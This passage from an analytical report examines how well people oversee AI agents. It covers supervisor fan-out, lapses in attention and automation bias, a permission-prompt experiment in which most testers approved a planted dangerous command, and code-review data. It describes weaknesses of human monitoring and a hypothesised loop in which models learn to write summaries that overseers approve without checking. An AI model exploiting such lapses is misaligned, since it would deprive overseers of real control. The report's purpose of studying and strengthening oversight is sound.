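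|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 6.6 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 9.6 | 6 minutes |
| 7 | 94% | 11.2 | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 99% | 11.9 | 25 minutes |

Five agents, the number the formula recommends, yield 9.6 results an hour instead of 12. Ten agents bring her close to 12, but only about four are running at any moment and the rest are waiting. The apparent gain also depends on her handling a result that has waited 25 minutes as quickly as a fresh one. If she needs 2 extra minutes to remember what it was about, each interaction takes 7 minutes and she can manage at most 8.6 an hour, which is fewer than she managed with five agents.

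So the practical ceiling is lower than the arithmetical one, by an amount that depends on how much delay the supervisor can accept and how much she forgets. In the last section, 360 minutes a day at 12 minutes per task allowed 30 tasks. An 80% load allows 24. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse, and a 70% limit would allow 21. She can do other work in the gaps, but each arriving result interrupts it.

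### What raises fan-out, and what it costs in oversight

Under the formula, fan-out rises with longer neglect time or shorter interaction time. If the agent in the example works for 40 minutes instead of 20, fan-out rises from five to nine. Halving the interaction time from 5 minutes to 2.5 has the same effect.

Longer runs also let the supervisor switch between agents less often. Ignoring switching time, an agent that works for 20 minutes and needs 5 minutes of attention has a fan-out of five, as does one that stops every 2 minutes for a half-minute approval. If she needs an extra minute to find her place each time, the first agent's fan-out falls to 4.3 and the second's to 2.3. This is a practical reason to avoid constant requests for permission. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has advised regulators against requiring manual approval of every action, saying this adds friction without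 necessarily making agents safer.

But each interruption she removes was a chance to catch a mistake. If an agent misreads its instructions in the first minute, a run of 40 minutes lets it build on the error for twice as long. Longer runs also tend to produce more to read. If a doubled run needs twice as much checking, fan-out stays at five, and she can reach nine only by checking half as closely. Olsen and Goodrich made a similar point about instructions. A robot that accepts a precise logical description of its goal could run unattended for a long time, but writing the description might take so much effort that its owner would have been better off with a simpler robot. They also noted that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, so a high fan-out can be a sign of slow agents.

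Shortening the interaction is sometimes the safer choice, because a better display can save time without reducing how much the reviewer examines. When Olsen and Wood shrank the display so that people had to scroll around the maze, the computed effort of an interaction rose by 25% to 46%, though the robots had not changed. For AI agents, the equivalent of a larger screen might be a single page showing the result, the original instruction, the changes and the test output.

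Other shortcuts make the supervisor rely on the software's judgment. If she reads only an agent's summary of its own work, she is trusting it to report its own errors. Software that decides which result she sees next saves her the effort of choosing, but she then depends on how it ranks urgency. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement, which on a windy night could be one pointed at trees in the car park. They add that people may need longer to understand a case when they don't know why the software picked it, which offsets some of the time saved.

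Giving the agents similar work has fewer drawbacks. An editor who checks ten help pages about the same product change has to understand the change only once. This favours narrow tasks of one type over a mixture, although someone who has just approved nine nearly identical pages may check the tenth less carefully.

### Measurements of people running several agents

The October 2026 study of Anthropic's own workforce by Wilmers and colleagues is the most detailed account of a company where supervising agents is ordinary work. It found six agent hours for every employee hour in August, which does not necessarily mean that each employee supervised six agents at once. At that ratio, an employee who works 8 hours would have 48 agent hours. That is six agents running at a time if all the hours fall within her working day, but only two if they are spread over 24 hours. One instruction may also start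 several agents that she never deals with separately. On the other hand, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the figure leaves out fleets of agents that run entirely on their own, so it understates how much agent work there is for people to check.

The study's measure of how long agents wait for people is even harder to interpret. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's article in Fortune both give it as about 80% of session time, but the summary line attached to the Fortune article gives it as 80% of session *delays*. If delays take up a quarter of a session, the second version means that the agent waits for a person for only 20% of the session.

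Even if the first version is correct, it does not show that people are overloaded. An agent that finishes an hour's work at five in the afternoon, and whose owner reads the result at nine the next morning, has waited for 94% of the session. If someone uses a single agent that answers in 1 minute, and she takes 4 minutes to read each answer and reply, the agent waits 80% of the time even though she has no queue. The measure would be more useful if it counted only the employee's working hours and separated the time she spent on that agent from the time she spent on others.

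The ratio of agent hours to employee hours gives a rough check. Agent hours exclude waiting, so if agents were active for only 20% of their sessions, a ratio of 6 would mean 30 hours of open sessions per employee hour. That is plausible only if people leave many sessions open overnight or forget about them.

Data from other companies suggest much lower numbers. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* used records of developers' work with coding agents and found that even those who had run several at once spent over 80% of their active time with a single agent. The heaviest users, who had reached a peak of four or more, spent 13.8% of their time with two agents and 3.9% with four or more, which works out to an average of about 1.3 agents. Jellyfish Research attributes this to attention, since a developer prompts one agent, waits, then prompts another, and the agents end up taking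 turns. But the records show what developers chose to do, and some may have had only one task worth delegating. Olsen and Wood called this task saturation when their robots ran out of maze to search. Active time also excludes agents that run while the developer is away.

Neither dataset can show whether a person who moves from one agent to four gets more good work done, because those who run four have probably picked suitable tasks and may be unusually good at it. Testing this would require researchers to randomly assign developers to run one, two or four agents on comparable tasks, then count the accepted results and the faults found later. The robot races came closer to this, because the researchers chose which robots people had, but unlike most office work, a maze has an obvious finish.

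In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, 20% of the staff surveyed said their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). One engineer compared it to looking after several children who all bring their worries with the same urgency. In the terms of the robot research, he has to choose which agent to attend to without any help from the agents.

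The growth of meta-work fits this account. According to Business Today, its share of interactive sessions more than doubled between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. That share does not measure how many minutes people spent on meta-work or whether it was useful. Meta-work can mean building a dashboard that halves an employee's interaction time and so nearly doubles her fan-out, but it can also mean spending the morning restarting stuck agents, which only adds to her workload.

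Meanwhile, employees have less time for supervision. Infobae reports that time in meetings rose 20% in a year, and 16% for technical staff who manage nobody. The company attributes this to people meeting to validate decisions that one person used to make alone. For someone who used to have ten hours of meetings a week, a 20% rise takes two more hours, or the time for ten tasks at 12 minutes each.

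## Why reviewers approve without reading when volume grows

When results arrive faster than a reviewer can check them, she can let them wait or approve them with less scrutiny. A growing queue annoys everyone who needs the work, but a careless approval may go unnoticed for months. Approving also tends to take one click, while refusing means explaining what is wrong. So every item can be approved even when there are more than people can properly check.

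Reviewers are more likely to approve without reading when they have too little time per item, when they monitor for long stretches, when faults are rare, or when they trust a machine that is usually right. Growing volume can create all four conditions at once, but they need different remedies. More time helps a reviewer who is rushing but may do little for one who no longer expects to find a fault.

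### How a record of approvals hides errors

Suppose reviewers receive V results a day, a share p of the results is faulty, and reviewers detect a share d of the faults. The number of escaped errors, the faulty results that pass review, is

escaped errors = V × p × (1 − d)

The organisation sees only the faults that its reviewers catch, which number V × p × d. Naito points out that institutions adjust their behaviour to the errors they see, so the number of errors that escape review can grow without anyone reacting.

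Take a reviewer who has 210 minutes a day for checking work that her colleagues have specified. One result in ten is faulty. She opens every result and divides her time equally among them, and she catches fewer faults as the time per result shrinks. (All figures here, including the detection rates, are illustrative.)

| Results per day | Minutes per check | Detection rate | Faults caught | Faults escaped | Share approved |
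|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 92% |
| 60 | 3.5 | 50% | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 120 | 1.75 | 25% | 3 | 9 | 97.5% |
| 210 | 1 | 10% | 2.1 | 18.9 | 99% |

From the top row to the bottom, volume rises sevenfold and escaped errors rise about thirtyfold. She catches two or three faults a day at every volume, so her log of rejected work looks steady while the share she approves climbs from 92% to 99%. A manager could easily conclude that the agents had improved. Even if they had improved enough that only 2% of results were faulty, about 3.8 faults would escape on the busiest day, six times as many as at the start.

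### Less time for each item

The best evidence that rushed reviewers become lenient comes from the US patent office, which sets the hours an examiner may spend on an application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2.

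Each promotion cuts the time an examiner has for the same kind of work. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed examiners through their promotions, using data on more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner with herself at other grades, so the results do not depend on whether strict or lenient people win promotion. Supervisors also assign most applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners do not receive better ones.

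As patent examiners got less time per application, they searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious. Obviousness rejections take the most time because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents and argue that a skilled person would have combined them. Between grades 7 and 14, as the hours per application roughly halved, the grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 68% in the data.

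Some of those extra grants might have been correct, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. The inventions that US examiners approved after a promotion were less likely to receive patents there. The highest promotions also let examiners decide without a senior colleague's sign-off, which could itself raise grant rates. But grant rates had already risen by 3.8 points between grades 7 and 9, where that supervision does not change.

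These examiners err towards approval because the law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot state grounds for refusal has to grant the patent. Many people who review the work of AI agents face a similar default, because they can approve without giving a reason. The patent reviews take an average of 19 hours, so a shortage of time can weaken long expert reviews as well as quick ones.

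### Attention over a long session

Psychologists use the term vigilance for watching over a long period for a signal that rarely comes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signals in the classic vigilance experiments appear briefly and then vanish, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Someone watching a live log of her agents' actions is doing a vigilance task, because a bad action scrolls out of sight. A finished report or a request for permission waits for her, so she can miss it only if her mind is elsewhere.

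People's minds wander even when the target stays in view. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rarer targets to drifting attention. Anthropic found that people supervising a coding agent blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

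### Rare faults

People also miss things because those things are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in the laboratory. Its participants missed 7% of targets when targets were present half the time and 30% when they were present 1% of the time, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

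It also occurs among experts doing their ordinary jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the routine work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancer still appeared in only about 1% of the images the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single sitting of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the single sitting. In that sitting, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

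The two settings differed in stakes as well as in the frequency of cancer, since no patient depended on the answers in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues reply that real patients should have made the radiologists more careful at work, which would have narrowed the gap. They think people respond to rarity by becoming less willing to call a doubtful case positive and by ending their search sooner. This is usually sensible, since most things that look like a rare target are something else.

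Some misses in laboratory tests may be hasty responses. In one set of experiments, people who had the chance to correct their last answer caught their mistakes. A reviewer of AI work might benefit from the same chance, if the action can wait or she can undo it.

For delegation, the low-prevalence effect means that a more reliable agent tends to get a less effective reviewer. It does not mean that reliability is a bad thing. If an agent got half of 1,000 results wrong and its reviewer missed 12% of the faults, 60 would escape. If it got 1% wrong and she missed 30%, only 3 would. The agent is making 50 times fewer errors and 20 times fewer get through, so the reviewer's decline has cost some of the gain but by no means all of it. Total escaped errors return to their old level only if volume then grows twentyfold. (The comparison borrows the radiologists' miss rates, which may not hold for other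 work.)

How rare each kind of fault is also matters. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but they spotted the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27% of cases. A reviewer may likewise become good at noticing an agent's usual slips, such as a wrong date, and still miss the one time it deletes a customer's records.

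### Trust in a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring a system that seems to be working. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and tied them to attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Anyone who runs several agents while doing their own work is in this position, and the agent they neglect is probably the one that has given them the least trouble.

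Even professionals can fail to use information that is in front of them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. In scenarios where the pilots could have found the error by looking, the error rate was around 55%. The article gives this figure only in passing, so it is best treated as a rough indication of how large the problem can be.

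In automation bias, unlike the low-prevalence effect, the reviewer is relying on a machine's claim. An airport screener can miss a knife without anyone telling her the bag is safe, but an agent usually delivers its work with a confident summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but the first fails when the agent departs from its plan, and the second fails when the tests do not cover the fault.

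### One dangerous command among many prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that showed many reviewers a known danger. Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this with having an automated classifier check each action and block the risky ones.

Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

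Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers had blocked.

Those numbers imply that testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5%, and that the other 110 got past both. A person working alongside the classifier would therefore have added very little protection in this test.

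Testers' block rate fell from 17% to 5% during long sessions, while the classifier's stayed the same. Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved the dangerous command, since about five in six did so even early on. The experiment also cannot show whether testers failed after 50 harmless prompts because they were tired, had learned to expect harmless prompts, or wanted to finish. Testers who reach 50 prompts may also differ from those who do not, for instance by reading less and clicking faster.

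Anthropic sells the product, built the classifier and published the result to justify making the classifier the default. The company also chose which commands counted as dangerous, and a classifier designed to block destructive commands should do well on clear examples of them. The comparison leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

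The setting may also have made the testers look worse than ordinary users. None of their own files were at risk, and they may reasonably have doubted that a command could do harm in a test environment. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the swapped-in commands did not have to fit the work in progress, which should have made them easier to notice. The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for people working on their own projects, but their rate would have to be several times higher for them to catch even half of such commands.

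Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm, the data covered only users who had agreed to share it, and users chose their own mode, so people with manual approval may have been doing different work.

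### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone can't establish it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 commands in 100 were harmless. In the table above, the approval rate rises because the reviewer is getting worse, but it would also rise if the agents were getting better. Only testing the reviewer on known faults, as in the experiment, can show whether the reviewer or the agents changed.

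In the same product, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that the kind of question affects how much thought people give to the answer, since they push back more often when asked about the direction of the work. The 39% does not measure how well people catch errors, though, because a plan is easier to judge against what the user wants, and a user may reject one because she has changed her mind.

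Many users have turned off some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. A measure of human review would also have to count the actions that never produced a prompt.

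### How the design of agents weakens reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the institute Data & Society, blame the way companies build agents. In their view, agents present their work in a format designed around the agent. The user receives a long, fast-moving record of reasoning, tool calls and plans, parts of which change or disappear, and has to judge each step as an expert while pursuing their own goal. Software companies measure speed and accuracy and leave users to work out how to oversee the result.

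Mitchell and colleagues add that supervising AI erodes the skills needed to supervise it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice for the moments when it fails. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who may get worse at noticing when someone has left out a clause on purpose. If this is right, a company cannot treat review capacity as a fixed number of hours, because each hour of a person's review becomes less effective over the years.

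They also describe a loop that could make matters worse. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version on such signals. That version writes summaries that are smoother and easier to skim, so overseers approve even more readily. This can happen without the developer intending it, because the training treats every approval as a careful one.

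The loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it potential. They note that AI systems increasingly provide the feedback used to train models. They regard that shift as a further loss of human correction, but it would also weaken the loop, because human approvals would have less influence on training. Their evidence of lost skill comes partly from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and partly from what developers say about their own work. Research that follows reviewers of AI agents over years would be more convincing.

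Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions, which requires keeping track of a whole plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. They accept that better explanations and logs would help but not that these would solve the problem, because an explanation can be wrong or can plant a conclusion in the reader's mind, and no interface prevents the tiredness of a long session.

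### Remedies

Forcing reviewers to slow down may not help them catch rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe's group to help people find more rare targets in laboratory searches. Making them respond more slowly failed, as did having two people search together. Detection improved only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people whether they were right. False alarms also increased, which in a company would mean sending good work back. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn.

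An organisation can test reviewers by planting known faults in the work they review. Mitchell and colleagues call these items canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Evans and colleagues showed that planting can be unobtrusive, since no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case during routine work, and they suggest using the method for regular quality audits. Planted faults let a manager measure the detection rate, d, which cannot be worked out from approval records.

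Measuring d takes time, however. With 100 planted faults, a manager can estimate a detection rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. At 7 minutes a check, reviewing them takes nearly 12 hours of reviewers' time. Someone also has to invent realistic faults and make sure the ones reviewers miss never reach a customer.

Planted faults could also make vigilance cheaper to reward. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that the pay needed to keep people checking consistently rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A simple case shows why. Suppose that a careful check costs a reviewer effort she values at $2, that it always finds a fault if there is one, and that she earns a bonus for each fault she finds. If one result in ten is faulty, a bonus of $20 makes checking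 worth her while. If one in a thousand is faulty, the bonus has to be $2,000. Planting a fault in one result out of 50 brings it down to about $100. (The figures are illustrative.)

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it cannot anchor them. They want companies to remove targets for how much work is approved, and to keep people from overseeing results they benefit from approving. That last rule would be hard to apply to most delegation, because the person who started the agent usually wants its work finished. They favour watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking properly.

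Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues think that people stop reading when an agent asks them to approve everything. They also recommend automatic checks for matters that need no judgment. The two differ on what remains for the person. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but if Mitchell and colleagues are right about lost practice, someone who has let the classifier handle everything else will be poorly prepared for those reviews.

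### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, override or disregard it, and intervene in its operation, and they must stay alert to automation bias. Much routine office work done by agents presumably falls outside the high-risk category. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

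Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether anyone could do it for every decision. The reviewer in the table above might have the training and authority that Article 14 calls for, but at 210 results a day she would still have one minute for each.

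## What happened to code review as AI output multiplied

Most software teams have a colleague review a change before someone merges it into the shared code. The author submits the change as a pull request, and reviewers comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it. Code-hosting sites log these steps, so researchers can compare how people checked work before and after AI agents arrived.

### A company that set out to double its output

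*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, officially measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound rather than as typical.

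He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with monthly logs of who used AI tools. Early adopters were already more productive, so a plain comparison of users with non-users would have credited the tools with a difference that existed before adoption. The researchers instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This works if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as everyone else. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports that assumption, but it can't rule out that keen developers changed other habits in the month they took up the tools.

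The company reached the target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. After controlling for changes that affected all developers in the same month, the researchers put the gain at 1.46 times. Other statistical methods give smaller gains, and one gives a result that chance could explain, so it is more certain that output rose than by how much. Splitting work into smaller pieces does not account for the rise, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the rise.

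### Where the extra pull requests went

More developers were also submitting work, so the company's total volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of human reviewers rose 1.5-fold, which doubled the load per reviewer. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. An AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

Since these are shares of a growing total, it helps to turn them into counts. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025. (The counts are this report's arithmetic from the published percentages, and assume that the starting percentages apply to that period.)

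| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

Reviews with comments grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

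Comments are an imperfect sign of care, since a thorough reviewer may find nothing to say and a careless one may leave a trivial remark. Approvals without comments would also have increased if agents had begun to write better code. But AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, which doesn't suggest that reviewers had less to question.

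AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. They went through no more rounds of revision than other changes and were just as likely to get a human reviewer, so reviewers did not review AI code more lightly than other code. Review thinned across all pull requests, about 90% of which were AI-authored by April 2026.

Review delays grew, as expected of a queue near capacity. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because fewer of them went through the human review queue. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes bypass that queue through AI review and automatic approval.

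All of these review trends describe one company over time, with no comparison group. The careful before-and-after design applies to each developer's output and cannot show how much the company would have automated its reviews anyway.

### Why steady quality measures are weak reassurance

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change declined slightly, which suggests that thinner review did not let much more bad code through. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but total pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%.

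He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-authored changes soon after merging them. Busy authors open more pull requests of every kind, so the researchers compared bug fixes with new features. Within a week of merging an AI-authored change, authors were no more likely to open a fix than a feature. The difference was 0.3 percentage points, well within what chance could produce.

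These results are evidence against the simplest fear, that quality collapses once people stop reading the code. He and colleagues give several reasons why the measures could still miss harm. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality if reviewers have become lenient or approve changes automatically. The AI-authored label may be applied mostly to safer changes. Reverts also make up a smaller share when the total number of changes grows quickly. Neither reverts nor quick fixes capture service failures, faults that surface months later, or code that works but is hard to maintain. Without data on which files each change touched, the researchers could only loosely link a fix to the change that needed it. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they cannot rule out slower harm.

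Reverts also reflect only the faults that somebody notices, so they can stay flat even as faults increase, just as an overloaded reviewer's rejections can.

### Review in open-source AI projects

In their audit proposal, Bodkin and colleagues analyse merged pull requests from 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compare those merged from October 2025 to June 2026 with those merged in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. They count a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

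Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 "fleet" accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. They defined the group by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the code, although the name suggests one person running many agents.

| Pull requests | Merged, March 2024 | Reviewed by a person | Merged, June 2026 | Reviewed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 17,417 | 78.0% | 33,535 | 78.8% |
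| Detected AI use | none | – | 9,697 | 71.2% |
| Fleet accounts | 745 | 48.2% | 7,781 | 19.8% |
| All (this report's arithmetic) | 18,162 | 77% | 51,013 | 68% |

The overall rate fell by about nine points, to the same 68% that He and colleagues found at their company. Nearly all of the fall comes from the fleet accounts. Ordinary contributors' changes were about as likely to get a reviewer in June 2026 (77%) as in March 2024 (78%). The fleet accounts produced far more than anyone could discuss with colleagues. Their changes largely went unreviewed, and the accounts' share of merged work rose from 4% to 15%.

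Two checks by Bodkin and colleagues weaken some of these findings. The gap between AI and other changes disappears when they weight each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its pull requests, which suggests that a few busy projects with small teams cause it. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter studied, people reviewed about 44% of fleet changes in June 2026, not much below the early 2024 rate, so much of the drop to 19.8% reflects projects that became active later.

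Discussion fell more consistently. Human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code dropped to 46% of their early 2024 level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for those with it, partly because changes got bigger. Even among changes without detected AI use, the average size grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.1 (calculated from the monthly figures). The line counts include generated files, which people don't normally comment on, so the drop in comments per thousand lines overstates the loss of attention by an unknown amount.

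The comparison between AI and other code is also imprecise, because the researchers detect AI use from traces such as a signature that the tool adds to the commit. Some tools leave no traces by default, and some projects remove them when they merge. The detected share of 17% is therefore a minimum for pull requests that used AI, and the "no detected AI use" group contains an unknown amount of AI code.

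Someone may still have checked a pull request that had no reviewer. A developer who asks an agent for a change and reads the result before submitting it has checked it in the sense that matters for the ceiling, just as the help-page editor checks her own agents' pages. But Bodkin and colleagues count her as the author if she submits it under her own name. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests on public projects. The corresponding figure for human-authored ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she doesn't.

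Their data also show a recovery in review. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-authored pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human-authored changes, which held steady at about 14%. People on those projects seem to have trusted agents too readily at first and then moved back towards their usual habits. At the company that He and colleagues studied, volume was rising to meet a management target, which may be why review declined there instead.

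### Whether AI review eased the load

In July and August 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed a random sample of developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of the 2,590 developers who gave usable responses, 82% had used AI to help them review code. Before the survey, the researchers interviewed 24 people, most of them chosen for heavy review loads.

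Among those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Forty-seven percent said reviews that were less thorough than they wanted had become more common, while 19% said they had become less common. One interviewee said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

Newman and colleagues tested four measures of exposure to AI review, such as whether a developer used it and how often. None was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Developers who reviewed with AI reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, so the result does not show that AI review makes things worse. Because so few non-users remain, the comparison also has little power to detect a benefit.

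Yet 78% of the respondents who answered said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Both results can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer has 210 minutes a day and takes 7 minutes per pull request, enough for 30. An AI summary cuts that to 5 minutes, enough for 42. If the number arriving has doubled to 60, she still falls 18 short every day. Developers can also overestimate such gains, as those in the METR trial did.

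Reviewing with AI also creates work. In a survey at one company, 54% of respondents said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 28% said the comments were hard or slow to verify that often. Only about 9% of the people contacted responded, and their opinions don't show how well AI reviewers actually catch faults.

Much of the extra effort starts with the author. About half of respondents said authors had become more likely to be unable to explain a change, and about a quarter said less likely. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries what makes an AI-authored pull request worth a reviewer's time. They wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond automatic tests and a person who would answer for the change afterwards. When these are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct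 them, so the time the author saved on the specification becomes extra review time.

When Newman and colleagues asked developers to pick the most helpful changes to how their organisations handle reviews, the developers most often chose an expectation that authors review their own pull requests first. This saves reviewers time by moving some of the work back to authors, but it saves human time overall only if authors, who already know the task, can find the same faults more quickly.

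### From code written to software released

Review is one of several steps between writing code and getting it to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, the resulting increase was only 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

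LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reported a starker contrast, with a 741% increase in code written and a 20% increase in releases. According to Quartz (2026), the 741% figure is for conversational assistants and counts lines of code. Lines of code are a poor measure of work because AI tools tend to write more lines for the same result, so comparing commits with releases is more informative.

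Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks further along the chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production function shows what this implies. Let X be AI effort, H human effort and Y output, each starting at 1, and give the two kinds of effort equal weight:

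Y = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

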